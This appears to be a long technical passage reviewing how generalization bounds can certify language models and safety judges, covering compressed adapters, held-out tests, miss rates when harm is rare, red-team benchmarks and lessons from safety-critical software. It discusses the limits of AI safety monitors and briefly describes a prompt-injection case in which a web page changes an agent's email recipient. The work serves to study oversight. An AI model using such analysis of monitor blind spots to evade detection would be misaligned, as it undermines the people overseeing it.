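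They tested this on Pythia, a family of open models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights, but dropped the largest because it did not compress properly. The bound on the loss improved with size as the training loss fell, the losses varied less from token to token, and compression degraded the models less. But these effects account for only a fraction of a nat in the gap between training loss and bound, and the two largest parts of that gap did not shrink. The claim in the title is therefore correct, but the gap itself narrowed only slightly. The bound again covers a compressed model with smoothed predictions, and it applies to redrawn tokens in contexts from the training data.

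### Bounding whole answers

Zhu and colleagues bound a more useful quantity, the proportion of new problems that a model gets right after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

Their proof must account for language models generating their answers partly at random. At each step the model gives every token a score, and these scores set the probabilities for randomly drawing the next token, so the draw depends on the model. The union bound compares all possible models on the same sample, so the proof requires a source of randomness that is the same for all of them.

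The *Gumbel-max* trick provides one. For every token in the vocabulary, draw a random number from a particular distribution (the Gumbel distribution), add it to the logarithm of the token's probability, and pick the token with the highest total. This gives exactly the same probabilities as the ordinary draw. Suppose the random numbers are 0.2 for "yes" and 1.5 for "no". A model that gives "yes" a 70% probability has totals of −0.16 and 0.30, so it answers "no". A model that gives "yes" 90% has totals of 0.09 and −0.80, so it answers "yes". Once the random numbers are fixed, each model's answer is fixed too, and the usual argument goes through. With m training problems, n answers to each, and a description of C bits, the result is

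accuracy on new problems ≥ measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( (C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m ).

A tight bound then requires a small C. Zhu and colleagues start from Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion weights. The student uses an adapter called TinyLoRA, which has 16 adjustable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in total. Fixed random matrices turn these numbers into changes to the weights. The student learns by *on-policy distillation*, in which it writes its own answers and gets feedback on every token from the teacher's probabilities. After training, the researchers round each number to one of five levels and compress the list, so the whole change fits in less than a kilobyte. On average, it is 14,796 times more compressible than the teacher's change.

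The last column of this table comes from putting their figures into the formula at 95% confidence. It includes about 2.2 percentage points to allow for measuring accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 problems instead of all of them.

| Task | Training problems | Description length (bits) | Penalty (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
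| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

This matches their report that the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the original model's, so the bound establishes that training improved performance on new problems of the same kind. The result depends on the compression. If the description for mathematics were 15,000 times longer, the penalty would be about 1,000 percentage points and the bound would guarantee nothing.

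The guarantee applies to the student, which keeps between 84% and 97% of the teacher's accuracy. In every domain except database queries, distillation and rounding lower accuracy by 6 to 11 points before the penalty in the bound applies. Part of the improvement over the original model may also come from learning the answer format, which improves performance on the task but not reasoning. The checker for general knowledge accepts only boxed answers, and the one for database queries requires particular tags.

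Like any bound whose complexity term measures only the change to a model, this one also requires that the original model's training data did not include these problems. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because the main datasets are public and came out before Qwen3.5-4B. The LLaMA2 bounds avoid this difficulty by measuring the complexity of the entire model, but they are much looser.

Despite these reservations, this result comes closest to what a safety case would need, because it concerns complete answers from a capable model. Zhu and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that such extreme compression works for models with hundreds of billions of weights. Extending the result to a different kind of problem would require a new labelled sample.

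### Certifying the model people actually use

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, leave the original model alone. They train a second, simpler model that has a good bound of its own, which they call a *surrogate*, and then measure how often the two disagree. If the original model gets an input wrong, then either the surrogate is wrong as well or the two models have given different answers. So

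error rate of the original ≤ error rate of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Counting disagreements between the original model and the surrogate requires only unlabelled data. The data must come from the same distribution, and neither model can have trained on it, although a version of the bound with a larger penalty lets the surrogate do so. The original model can have any design, and its size does not appear in the bound.

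They applied this to two ordinary image classifiers, one for MNIST with a test error of 0.50% and one for CIFAR-10 with 5.84%. These are the upper bounds on the original models' error rates, with different ways of building the surrogate.

| Surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed model | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Network with random weights (PAC-Bayes) | 4.83% | 28.13% |
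| Trained on a subset picked by the Pick-To-Learn algorithm | 3.90% | 57.13% |

Earlier bounds that apply to unmodified networks were far looser. One was 86.55% on MNIST and 90.58% on CIFAR-10, and another exceeded 100% by many orders of magnitude.

Even with unlimited data, this method cannot give the original model a bound below the surrogate's own error rate. On CIFAR-10, the compressed surrogate was wrong on about 15% of test images and the original on about 6%, so the two must disagree on at least about 9%. The bound adds this disagreement to the surrogate's error, so it could not fall below about 24%. If a developer improves the original model and keeps the same surrogate, the two will probably disagree more often and the bound will get worse.

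The best bounds came mostly from testing a trained network on data it had not used, and compression added little. A surrogate trained on a random subset can be tested on the remaining examples, and Bazinet and colleagues note that this is really a test-set bound, with no penalty for complexity. Their compressed surrogates also started from trained networks. For CIFAR-10, they trained a network on half of the training set, then used the other half to train a small compressed change to it and compute the bound. The lowest bounds came from changes of about 30 bytes that barely improved the network, if at all.

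The results are weaker for language models. The researchers fine-tuned DistilBERT and GPT-2 to classify product reviews as positive or negative, using a loss that cannot exceed 0.18. DistilBERT had a test loss of 0.012 and a bound of 0.059. GPT-2 had a slightly lower test loss, 0.010, but its bound was 0.152, which is close to the maximum.

The same inequality may be more practical for limiting how much accuracy changes when a developer replaces one model with another, which it can do even if neither model has a useful bound by itself. For versions of these two models compressed to 4 bits per weight, the bound on disagreement with the originals was about 2%. A developer can use this to extend a guarantee from a compressed classifier to the original, though it applies only to a choice among a few labels and not to open-ended text.

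### Do the bounds explain why networks generalize?

The dispute goes back to a 2016 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained image classifiers on the correct labels and then on random labels. The networks fitted both almost perfectly, although there is nothing to learn from random labels. So a network that can fit noise can still do well on real data, and a theory based only on what a network could fit makes the same prediction for real and random labels.

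One response is that the standard explanation fails because it relies on *uniform convergence*, a guarantee that training error and population risk are close for every model in a class. No useful guarantee of this kind can hold for all networks that are large enough, because some of them can be right on every training example and wrong almost everywhere else. In their paper on SubLoRA, Lotfi and colleagues credit Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) with the conclusion that uniform convergence is impossible across such a general class.

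Wilson replies that PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already deal with this, because their margin differs from model to model. A network that memorizes its sample and fails elsewhere will usually need a long description, which makes its bound too high to be informative. Zhang and colleagues had proposed that any good measure of generalization must give different results for real and random labels, and Wilson argues that these bounds meet this requirement. Dziugaite and Roy's method gives an informative bound for networks trained on real MNIST labels and a vacuous one for noisy labels. Similarly, when Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the tokens within each text sequence, the bound on top-1 error became vacuous.

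This is a good answer to the claim that generalization in large networks contradicts known theory. But the bounds leave a lot unexplained. Dziugaite and Roy said that they could demonstrate some generalization without accounting for its full extent. Their bound explains why the error rate is below 22%, but not why it is closer to 3%. The problem is worse for GPT-2, because the informative bound applies to the SubLoRA model. The ordinary model generalizes much better, but its bound of 70.76 bits doesn't explain any of that generalization.

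The bounds also take a trained model's compressibility as given, without explaining why training produces compressible models. Wilson suggests this is mainly because, as a network grows, solutions that fit the data and tolerate small changes to the weights take up a much larger share of the space of solutions, and these are also the compressible ones. He cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they fit the data. The resulting networks generalized about as well as ones trained by SGD. If that holds for larger models, most of the useful inductive bias comes from the architecture and the data rather than from the training algorithm. But guessing weights is feasible only for small problems, and Wilson calls the stronger bias toward compressible solutions in larger models an open question.

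Finzi and colleagues use the training curve to estimate how much information a model has absorbed from its data. For each training token, they take the loss when the token first appeared, subtract the final model's loss on it, and add up the differences. By this measure, a model that learns quickly and then stops improving has absorbed little information. For Pythia, the estimate grew roughly as the square root of the number of weights, so the information per training token fell as the models got larger. The estimate isn't a strict upper bound, because it relies on the final model being close to the best possible way to compress the data. It was also looser than simply counting bits for every Pythia model they tested, although the trend suggests that it would become tighter at about 20 to 30 billion weights.

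If the trend continues, developers could predict roughly how compressible a model will be before they train it, whereas all the other results require measuring a finished model. But the prediction assumes the shape of the training curve, and Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that they have not explained why the curve has that shape or why the complexity is low.

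## Can a safety error rate be bounded, and is a held-out test better?

Developers can bound a safety error rate, and for small safety judges the bounds can come within a percentage point or two of the error rates measured in testing. Lamb and colleagues computed such bounds using the same data for training and certification. But a developer who sets aside a few hundred labelled examples can usually get a bound about as good or better. When harmful outputs are rare, both kinds of bound give only a weak limit on how many of them a judge misses.

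### Certifying safety judges

Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned each of five existing judges on four benchmarks of text that people had labelled safe or unsafe. Two of the judges are from Meta's Llama Guard 3 family, with 1 and 8 billion weights, and three are from Alibaba's Qwen3Guard family, with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion. Egida consists of attempts to get around a model's safety training, with answers from ten open models. OpenAI Moderation has user prompts without answers, and Aegis 2.0 has prompts and answers. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the largest benchmark, has answers that a small language model, Alpaca-7B, gave to provocative questions, labelled by hired crowdworkers.

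Standard LoRA adapters had vacuous bounds in every case. Even a judge that makes no errors needs a description of less than about one bit per training example to get an upper bound below 50%. On BeaverTails, the LoRA descriptions are 0.8 million to 28 million bits long, which is at least 2.7 bits per example.

The shortest adapter, LoRA-GT, is a variant of TinyLoRA with one to four adjustable numbers per layer, which the researchers round to a few bits each after training. Llama Guard 3 8B has 32 layers, so with one number per layer and 2 bits per number, the adapter takes 64 bits. LoRA-GT also stores one 16-bit scale factor for the whole network, which the decoder uses to turn the rounded values back into usable ones, bringing the total to 80 bits. An earlier version stored a separate scale factor for each layer, for a total of 576 bits.

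LoRA-GT got the tightest bound, or *certificate*, in all 40 combinations of model, benchmark and loss. These are the ranges across the five judges, with 95% confidence:

| Benchmark | Training examples | Error rate on test data | Certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 14.3–20.4% | 36.0–39.5% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 13.4–20.2% | 25.8–30.5% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 13.9–28.2% | 17.8–32.2% |
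| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.2–21.3% | 16.9–22.6% |

The certificates are informative. On BeaverTails, a judge that labeled everything unsafe would be wrong about 45% of the time. Lamb and colleagues also bounded the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the label. Their Brier score bounds on BeaverTails are between 0.129 and 0.160, while a judge that always gave a probability of 50% would score 0.25.

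Short descriptions reduce accuracy somewhat. The ordinary LoRA judges err on 14.0% to 14.6% of the BeaverTails test data, and the LoRA-GT judges err on 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points more. Most of the increase comes from having few adjustable parameters, and rounding them adds little.

### Where the 16.9% comes from

On Egida, the certificates are about twice the measured error rates, because 792 examples are too few for a tight bound even when the description is very short. On BeaverTails, each certificate is only 0.6 to 1.8 points above the measured error rate, so the judge's mistakes account for 91% to 97% of the certificate.

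The best of them, Qwen3Guard 8B, has a measured error rate of 16.2% and a certificate of 16.9%. By a rough calculation, its certificate would still be about 16.3% if the adapter took no bits. A better code or a stronger bias towards simplicity could therefore lower it by only about half a percentage point, unless it also led to a judge that makes fewer mistakes. On the two larger benchmarks, rounding to 4 bits instead of 2 gave a tighter average certificate, because the extra errors from 2-bit rounding raised the certificate more than the saved bits lowered it.

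Some of the judge's apparent mistakes may reflect disagreement among the people who labelled the data. Ji and colleagues report that their crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels, and *CourtGuard* (2026), a study of adaptable safety judges, treats this as evidence that many cases are borderline. If all crowdworkers mislabelled cases independently and equally often, this level of agreement would imply that each was wrong about 10% of the time. A perfect judge would then appear to be wrong about 10% of the time too, and no bound computed from these labels could be expected to fall below that rate.

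The examples are also less independent than the theorem requires. BeaverTails has 333,963 labels, but they cover only 99,734 distinct question-and-answer pairs and 16,851 distinct prompts. If only the prompts counted as independent, the training portion would have about 15,000 examples and the 16.9% certificate would rise to roughly 20%. That would still be informative, but the gap of less than a point is partly due to counting the same material several times.

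### Setting data aside instead

A *held-out bound* uses examples that played no part in training or choosing the judge. Because the judge is already fixed when the developer looks at these examples, the bound needs no prior and has no penalty for complexity. With k held-out examples and an error rate of r on them, the version that Lamb and colleagues use for comparison is

kl(r‖R) ≤ ln(1/δ) / k,

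solved for the largest population risk R, as with the Seeger–Langford bound.

The experiments varied the share of the training data held out from 0.1% to 50%. With very small shares, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter than the held-out bound, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter at a share of about 10% on these two benchmarks and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other.

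Lamb and colleagues present this as an advantage of PAC-Bayes when labelled data are scarce, since a tenth of a small dataset is a substantial share. But the absolute numbers are small, with the crossover at about 79 examples on Egida, 134 on OpenAI Moderation and 290 on Aegis. Suppose a judge errs on 16 of 79 held-out examples. The formula gives an upper bound of about 33%, which is lower than any of the Egida certificates. An exact binomial calculation gives about 29%, the largest error rate at which 16 or fewer mistakes would still occur 5% of the time.

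Losing a tenth of the training data also seems to do little harm. In another experiment, the researchers chose among LoRA-GT settings for Llama Guard 3 1B either by the tightest certificate or by the lowest error on a held-out 10% of the data. The judges chosen by held-out error were trained on only 90% of the examples, but their average test error was 20.9%, against 21.7% for those chosen by certificate. On Egida, the difference was larger, 16.8% against 20.4%, because the adapter with the tightest certificate was shorter and less accurate. However, the Egida test set has only 196 examples, so that difference amounts to about seven answers.

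A held-out bound also lets the developer keep the more accurate judge. The ordinary LoRA version of Qwen3Guard 8B errs on 14.1% of the 33,396 BeaverTails test examples, which gives an upper bound of about 14.7% after allowing for the choice of the best of six LoRA settings. PAC-Bayes can certify only the compressed version, with an upper bound of 16.9%. The held-out method uses extra labelled data in this comparison, but a developer with 300,000 training examples could easily set aside a tenth of them.

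When data are extremely scarce, holding some out for testing can make the classifier much less accurate. *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* (Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2021) studied simple artificial classification problems with 30 to 60 examples, optimizing the learning method separately for each kind of bound to see how tight each could get. The exact binomial bound on held-out data still gave the tightest guarantee, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. But the classifier it certified had roughly twice the true error rate of the PAC-Bayes classifier trained with the same split. A developer with 30 examples may therefore have to choose between a more accurate classifier and a tighter guarantee.

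### Letting part of the data choose the prior

Between the two methods is the *data-dependent prior*. The theorem requires the prior to be independent only of the examples used to measure the empirical risk. An analyst can therefore split n examples into a first group of m, which shape the prior, and a second group of n − m, which certify the model. Training can use all n. The bound becomes

kl(E_Q[r] ‖ E_Q[R]) ≤ (KL(Q‖Pₘ) + ln(2√(n−m)/δ)) / (n−m),

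where Pₘ is the prior learned from the first group and r is the error rate on the second.

If m is zero, this is an ordinary PAC-Bayes bound. If training stops after the first group, the posterior equals the prior, so the KL divergence is zero and the result is a held-out bound with a slightly larger logarithm. Between these two cases, the model can keep learning from the second group, and the KL penalty depends only on how far those examples move it.

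Using some of the data to shape the prior can help a great deal, because a prior fixed without any data is "a wild guess" about where training will end up, as *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) puts it. In *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020), Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues constructed a problem with 100 examples in which the bound is vacuous even with the best possible prior that ignores the sample. When the first 24 examples shape the prior, the bound falls to about 15%. On the ten-digit version of MNIST, they obtained a bound of 11% for networks with weights close to those SGD had found, compared with a previous best published bound of 46%. On CIFAR-10, training a network directly to lower the bound gave an error rate of about 20% and a bound of about 23%.

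*Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) lets the prior depend on the whole sample without splitting the data, provided that no single example can influence the prior much. It adjusts the bound to compensate for this dependence.

The guardrail models that Lamb and colleagues fine-tuned act much like a prior learned from earlier data. They already recognized most unsafe text, so a few dozen numbers were enough to adapt them to a new benchmark.

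### What a PAC-Bayes bound adds

The practical benefit of a PAC-Bayes bound is that developers can use every labelled example for both training and certification. Comparing many settings on the same data adds only a few bits to the bound's complexity term, although a held-out set can also support several comparisons if the developer divides δ among the candidates.

PAC-Bayes and compression bounds can also help explain why a model generalizes. A held-out bound gives the same result for a thousand-bit adapter and a million-bit adapter if they make the same number of mistakes, so it does not help explain why either generalizes. Dziugaite and colleagues call held-out bounds "useless for understanding" for this reason. They also say that someone who only wants the tightest bound should train on most of the data and hold out a small part.

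Lower complexity does not always mean lower error, however. Lamb and colleagues found that ordering the adapter types by description length also ordered them by certificate in 39 of 40 cases, but much of that agreement arises because the certificate is calculated partly from description length. Measured errors do not follow the same order. The ordinary LoRA judges have by far the longest descriptions but the lowest test error on BeaverTails.

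For a safety case, both methods give an upper limit on average error over the distribution the examples came from. Both require that the base model was not trained on those examples, and Lamb and colleagues know of no such overlap with their benchmarks. Neither limit is guaranteed to hold for a different monitored model, since *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a judge's error rates can change from one agent to another.

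### When harmful outputs are rare

A judge can make two kinds of mistake: it can miss a harmful output or raise a false alarm about a harmless one. If a share p of outputs is harmful, then

average error = p × miss rate + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate.

Suppose a certificate limits the average error to 0.17. All the errors could be misses, so the most it establishes about the miss rate is

miss rate ≤ 0.17 / p.

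In BeaverTails, 55% of the examples are unsafe, so the miss rate is at most 31%. If 20% of outputs were harmful, the limit would be 85%. If 17% or fewer were harmful, the limit would be 100% or more, so the certificate would not rule out a judge that misses every harmful output.

Deployed systems are probably far below that threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a month-long trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic's safety classifiers would have refused 0.05% of queries. Cyber Daily's *OpenAI says 1.2m users discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week* (2025) reports OpenAI's estimate that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. These figures suggest that dangerous material is uncommon in ordinary use, though neither measures the share of outputs that are harmful. If p were 0.05%, a judge that approved everything would have an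 average error of 0.05%, far lower than that of any judge in the table.

A judge with a 17% error rate on both harmful and harmless outputs would also be impractical at that base rate. It would flag about 17% of all traffic, according to the formula for a judge's flag rate in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), and only about one in 410 flagged outputs would be harmful.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) proves the same limit for AI agents that act by filling in fields, such as an email's recipient and text. An outside web page may legitimately influence the text but should never change the recipient. If the average violation rate is at most α, the rate for a type of field that makes up a share p of the total is guaranteed only to be at most α/p, and the average alone gives no better limit. On one benchmark, a system calibrated to a 10%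 average limit had violations in 2.9% of all fields but let through every attack on the fields that determine where an action is directed.

The remedy is to certify the miss rate on harmful examples alone. False alarms then don't affect the result, and the miss rate stays the same if only the share of harmful outputs changes. Researchers can certify this rate with either kind of bound. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates a judge's accuracy separately for each true label from a human-labelled set, and *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Bound on Confusion Matrix for Multi-Class Classification* (2012) bounds the errors on each class instead of the overall average.

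But only harmful examples now count towards the sample. BeaverTails has about 166,000 in the training portion, so certifying the miss rate there would add little to the penalty. It would add much more in rarer categories. This table gives the number of harmful examples needed for 95% confidence if the judge misses none of them. The last column assumes that the developer finds the held-out examples by labelling random outputs, of which 0.05% are harmful.

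| Miss rate to certify | Harmful examples, held-out bound | Harmful examples, PAC-Bayes with an 80-bit adapter | Outputs to label for the held-out bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | about 660 | about 58,000 |
| 1% | 299 | about 7,050 | about 598,000 |

Even 80 bits is a long description when the sample has only a few dozen harmful examples, so PAC-Bayes loses much of its appeal for small samples, where it was supposed to help most. A developer using PAC-Bayes can train on the same examples used to compute the bound, but needs more than twenty times as many as a held-out test would.

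Developers can avoid most of the labelling by writing harmful examples or prompting a model to produce them. The bound then applies to that collection, which may differ from the harmful outputs that occur in use. Developers could also label only the outputs that the judge flags, but they would not see the harmful outputs it misses.

Rahman and colleagues ran into this shortage with fields that contain credentials, such as passwords. Their method uses labelled examples to set a threshold and guarantees an upper limit on the average violation rate. With n examples, that limit can't be lower than 1/(n + 1). They had at most 22 examples of credential fields per data split, so the lowest limit they could guarantee averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore pooled credentials with other high-risk fields, which makes a guarantee possible but means it is again partly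 an average across different kinds of field.

The same problem arises within the harmful class, because a certified miss rate gives a missed insult the same weight as missed instructions for a weapon. BeaverTails has 14 categories of harm. Certifying a miss rate of at most 1% in all 14 at once, with 95% overall confidence, would require about 560 harmful examples per category with no misses. There may be no real examples of the rarest and most serious failures.

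## Can a bound on average error limit a rare catastrophe?

A bound on average error does limit how often a model does harm, provided that every harmful act counts as an error. Suppose a bound shows that an AI agent makes errors on at most a share ε of its tasks. Its harmful acts are among those errors, so

P(harmful act) ≤ P(error) ≤ ε

for tasks drawn from the same distribution. If a safety judge has an error bound of 16.9%, the harmful outputs that it wrongly approves make up at most 16.9% of all outputs. This holds however rare harmful outputs are, whereas the limit on the judge's miss rate becomes useless when they are rare. The difficulty is that a widely used system needs a far smaller ε.

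### How small the error rate has to be

If a model does harm once in a million uses and people use it a billion times a day, the expected number of harmful acts is 1,000 a day. Over N uses,

P(at least one harmful act) ≤ N × ε.

This is the union bound again, so it holds even if failures tend to occur together.

Clymer and colleagues gave a 0.1% chance of catastrophe during a deployment window as an example of a threshold. At a billion uses a day, a 30-day window includes 30 billion uses. If any single harmful act could be the catastrophe, ε can be at most about 3 in 100 trillion to meet that threshold. If only one harmful act in a million would lead to a catastrophe, ε can be a million times larger, about 3 in 100 million. But the developer then needs evidence for that one-in-a-million figure, which corresponds to the last factor in the product that Balesni and colleagues proposed.

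Civil aviation requires fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. According to Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a thousand aircraft that just meet this requirement would together have about a 10% chance of such a failure in 30 years. That implies roughly 100 million flight hours in total. An AI service used a billion times a day has ten times as many chances to fail in one day as that fleet has in 30 years.

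No theorem can determine what failure rate is acceptable. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes publicly setting a maximum failure rate for AI systems in advance, and compares this to setting a speed limit, which accepts some accidents for the sake of mobility.

### Three over n

Suppose a developer tests a fixed model on n independent inputs and sees no harmful act. A model fixed in advance needs no description, so the earlier bound for error-free models reduces to ln(1/δ)/n. At 95% confidence, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so the true rate of harmful acts, p, satisfies

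p ≤ 3/n.

By the *rule of three*, the developer needs about three billion trials without a failure to certify a failure rate of one in a billion. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* points out that the calculation also assumes that the tester recognizes every failure and that test cases occur with the same probabilities as in real use.

A tighter inequality could not lower this floor. Suppose a method gave a bound of 1/n after a clean record. If the true rate were 2/n, about 14% of samples of size n would be clean, and the bound would be false for all of them, so the method could not have 95% confidence. Only different information would help, such as results from a targeted search for rare outputs.

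Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% only raises the floor from 3/n to 6.9/n. Complexity raises it much more. When the developer trains and certifies on the same examples, the description length counts again, and each bit adds (ln 2)/n, or about 0.69/n. Four or five bits therefore add about as much as the 95% confidence requirement does. This table gives the number of correctly labelled, failure-free examples needed for 95% confidence. Two million bits is within the range that Lamb and colleagues measured for ordinary LoRA adapters.

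| Rate to certify | No complexity cost | 80-bit update | Two-million-bit update |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in a thousand | 3,000 | 58,000 | 1.4 billion |
| One in a million | 3 million | 58 million | 1.4 trillion |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 58 billion | 1.4 quadrillion |

The first column of numbers also shows the most that a simplicity bias could help such a bound. Even if training favoured simple models so strongly that an analyst could name the final model in advance, the description could be no shorter than zero bits, and the bound would still be at least 3/n.

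Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the same arithmetic to sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. One such set, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, so a clean record on it, with no harmful answers, limits the harm rate to about 0.57%. Kaur then asks how far a clean record should shift belief between two hypotheses, one with twice the harm rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1%, 520 clean answers reduce the odds of the higher rate by a factor of nearly 14. If it is 0.1%, the odds fall by a factor of only 1.3, and a single harmful answer would be stronger evidence than the clean record. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean record cannot halve the odds if the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000.

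Kaur concludes that benchmarks are adequate for common harms but far too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A stricter scoring rule would help by also counting borderline answers, which are more common, but the developer would then have to show how borderline answers relate to catastrophic ones. Better attacks would help too. If an attack worked on 90% of attempts against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one failed attempt would provide as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts at a harm rate of 0.1%. This comparison requires knowing those two percentages, which is hard for a kind of failure that nobody has seen.

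### Why next-token loss hides rare events

Many of the bounds for language models limit the average loss on the next token, and this average hardly responds to rare events. Suppose the loss on any token is at most 20 nats and a catastrophic event affects one token in 100 million. Even if the loss on those tokens went from zero to the maximum, the average would rise by only

10⁻⁸ × 20 = 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

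In the illustration by Finzi and colleagues, the bound was about 1.8 nats above the training loss, which is nine million times the change of 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Ordinary variation in the loss would also hide the change. If the loss typically varies by about 3 nats from one token to the next, reducing the noise in the average to 2 × 10⁻⁷ nats would take more than 200 trillion independent tokens, while the LLaMA2 bounds used 1.2 trillion.

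Harmful text might not raise the loss, because a model that accurately predicts the next word in a recipe for poison has a low loss on that recipe.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Engineers faced this problem decades ago, when software began to control aircraft and nuclear reactors. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is ten billion hours, or more than a million years. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

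Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined ways around this. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In an experimental program, the failure rate fell from 98% of inputs to 0.08% as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini explain that testing finds the most frequent faults first, so the rest are harder to find and fixing each one helps less. They cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

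Redundancy could also make catastrophic failures rarer. If three separately written programs vote, and each fails independently on one run in a million, at least two will fail on only about three runs in a trillion. But programmers tend to mishandle the same difficult inputs. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict.

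A long test might not reveal the problem. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably include no joint failures, even though they would be hundreds of times more common than independence implies. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of two AI safety judges, because the second may well miss an output that the first missed.

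Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that rarely receive an input but can be tested quickly. If a system gets one input a month and testers can try ten a second, the testing time falls to about 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back after 20 years in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, likewise accept that cheap computing makes much longer simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the *test oracle*, which decides whether each output was a failure, can be trusted. Littlewood and Strigini stand by their basic message but say they never set a fixed numerical limit, although others often suppose they did. The lowest failure rate someone can establish depends on the system and the evidence.

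The doubt about the oracle is especially serious for AI. A service with a billion uses a day produces three billion outputs in three days, but someone has to decide which of them were harmful. Suppose a safety judge screens the outputs first, misclassifying 17% of both harmful and harmless ones, and people check everything it flags. The judge catches 83% of harmful outputs, so the floor rises only from 3/n to about 3.6/n. But to certify a rate of one in a billion, people would have to check about 600 million flagged outputs. The judge would also have to catch 83% of catastrophic outputs in particular, and there may be no real examples to test that on. If the outputs come from real use, the developer also gets the evidence only after deploying the system.

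In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop accepts that prior testing cannot establish the safety that avionics requires, and asks whether the software has to be so reliable. It may not have to be if another safeguard stops most failures from becoming accidents. The evidence then has to cover that safeguard and the chance that it fails at the same time as the software.

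### How prior evidence can reduce testing

The rule of three uses only the test results. Someone with other reasons to trust a system can express them as a probability distribution over possible failure rates, then update it on the test results using Bayes' rule. Littlewood and Strigini found that this makes little difference without strong prior beliefs. If an observer starts out ignorant and sees a program run for t hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. The observer would therefore need to see a billion hours of failure-free testing to give the program even odds of surviving another billion.

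Stronger prior beliefs can greatly reduce the amount of testing needed. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) asked how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who have about one fatality per 92 million miles. The rule of three gives 275 million miles. Their alternative requires only the assessor's probability, before any road testing, that the car meets a stricter engineering goal, here a fatality rate one hundredth that of human drivers. They then assume the worst distribution of failure rates consistent with that belief.

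An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand needs 69 million miles, while one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. Failure-free driving multiplies the odds that the car is safe enough, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Reaching that level takes roughly a doubling from 9 to 1, but a 171-fold increase from 1 to 9. By the same reasoning, an AI developer with 90% prior confidence in a similarly strict goal could certify a rate of one in a billion with about 750 million trials instead of three billion. A developer with 95% prior confidence would already meet the required level and need no trials. No amount of testing could support a rate below the engineering goal, because the assessor has expressed no belief about such rates.

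The difficult part is justifying the prior confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, suggest that this confidence could come from experience with similar systems, or from a separate safety mechanism simple enough for engineers to verify. They note that nobody can yet prove a machine-learning design correct, and they expect some reliability targets to remain too high to verify. Even a perfect track record gives limited confidence. If a development method has produced n reliable systems out of n, Littlewood and Strigini, again starting from ignorance, put the probability that the next will be reliable at (n + 1)/(n + 2), which is about 92% after ten successes.

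*Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* (Strigini and Povyakalo, 2013) starts from the probability that a program has no dangerous faults. A program without such faults never fails dangerously, so the program's chance of running safely for any length of time is at least this probability. Suppose the probability is 50% before a fleet of cars uses the program for a year without a dangerous failure. In the worst case, the chance of a second year without one is above 80%. With a prior probability of 90%, it is above 95%. Over much longer future periods, these worst-case chances fall towards 50% and 90%. By the same formula, reducing the worst-case chance of failure in the second year to 0.1% would require a prior probability of about 99.6%.

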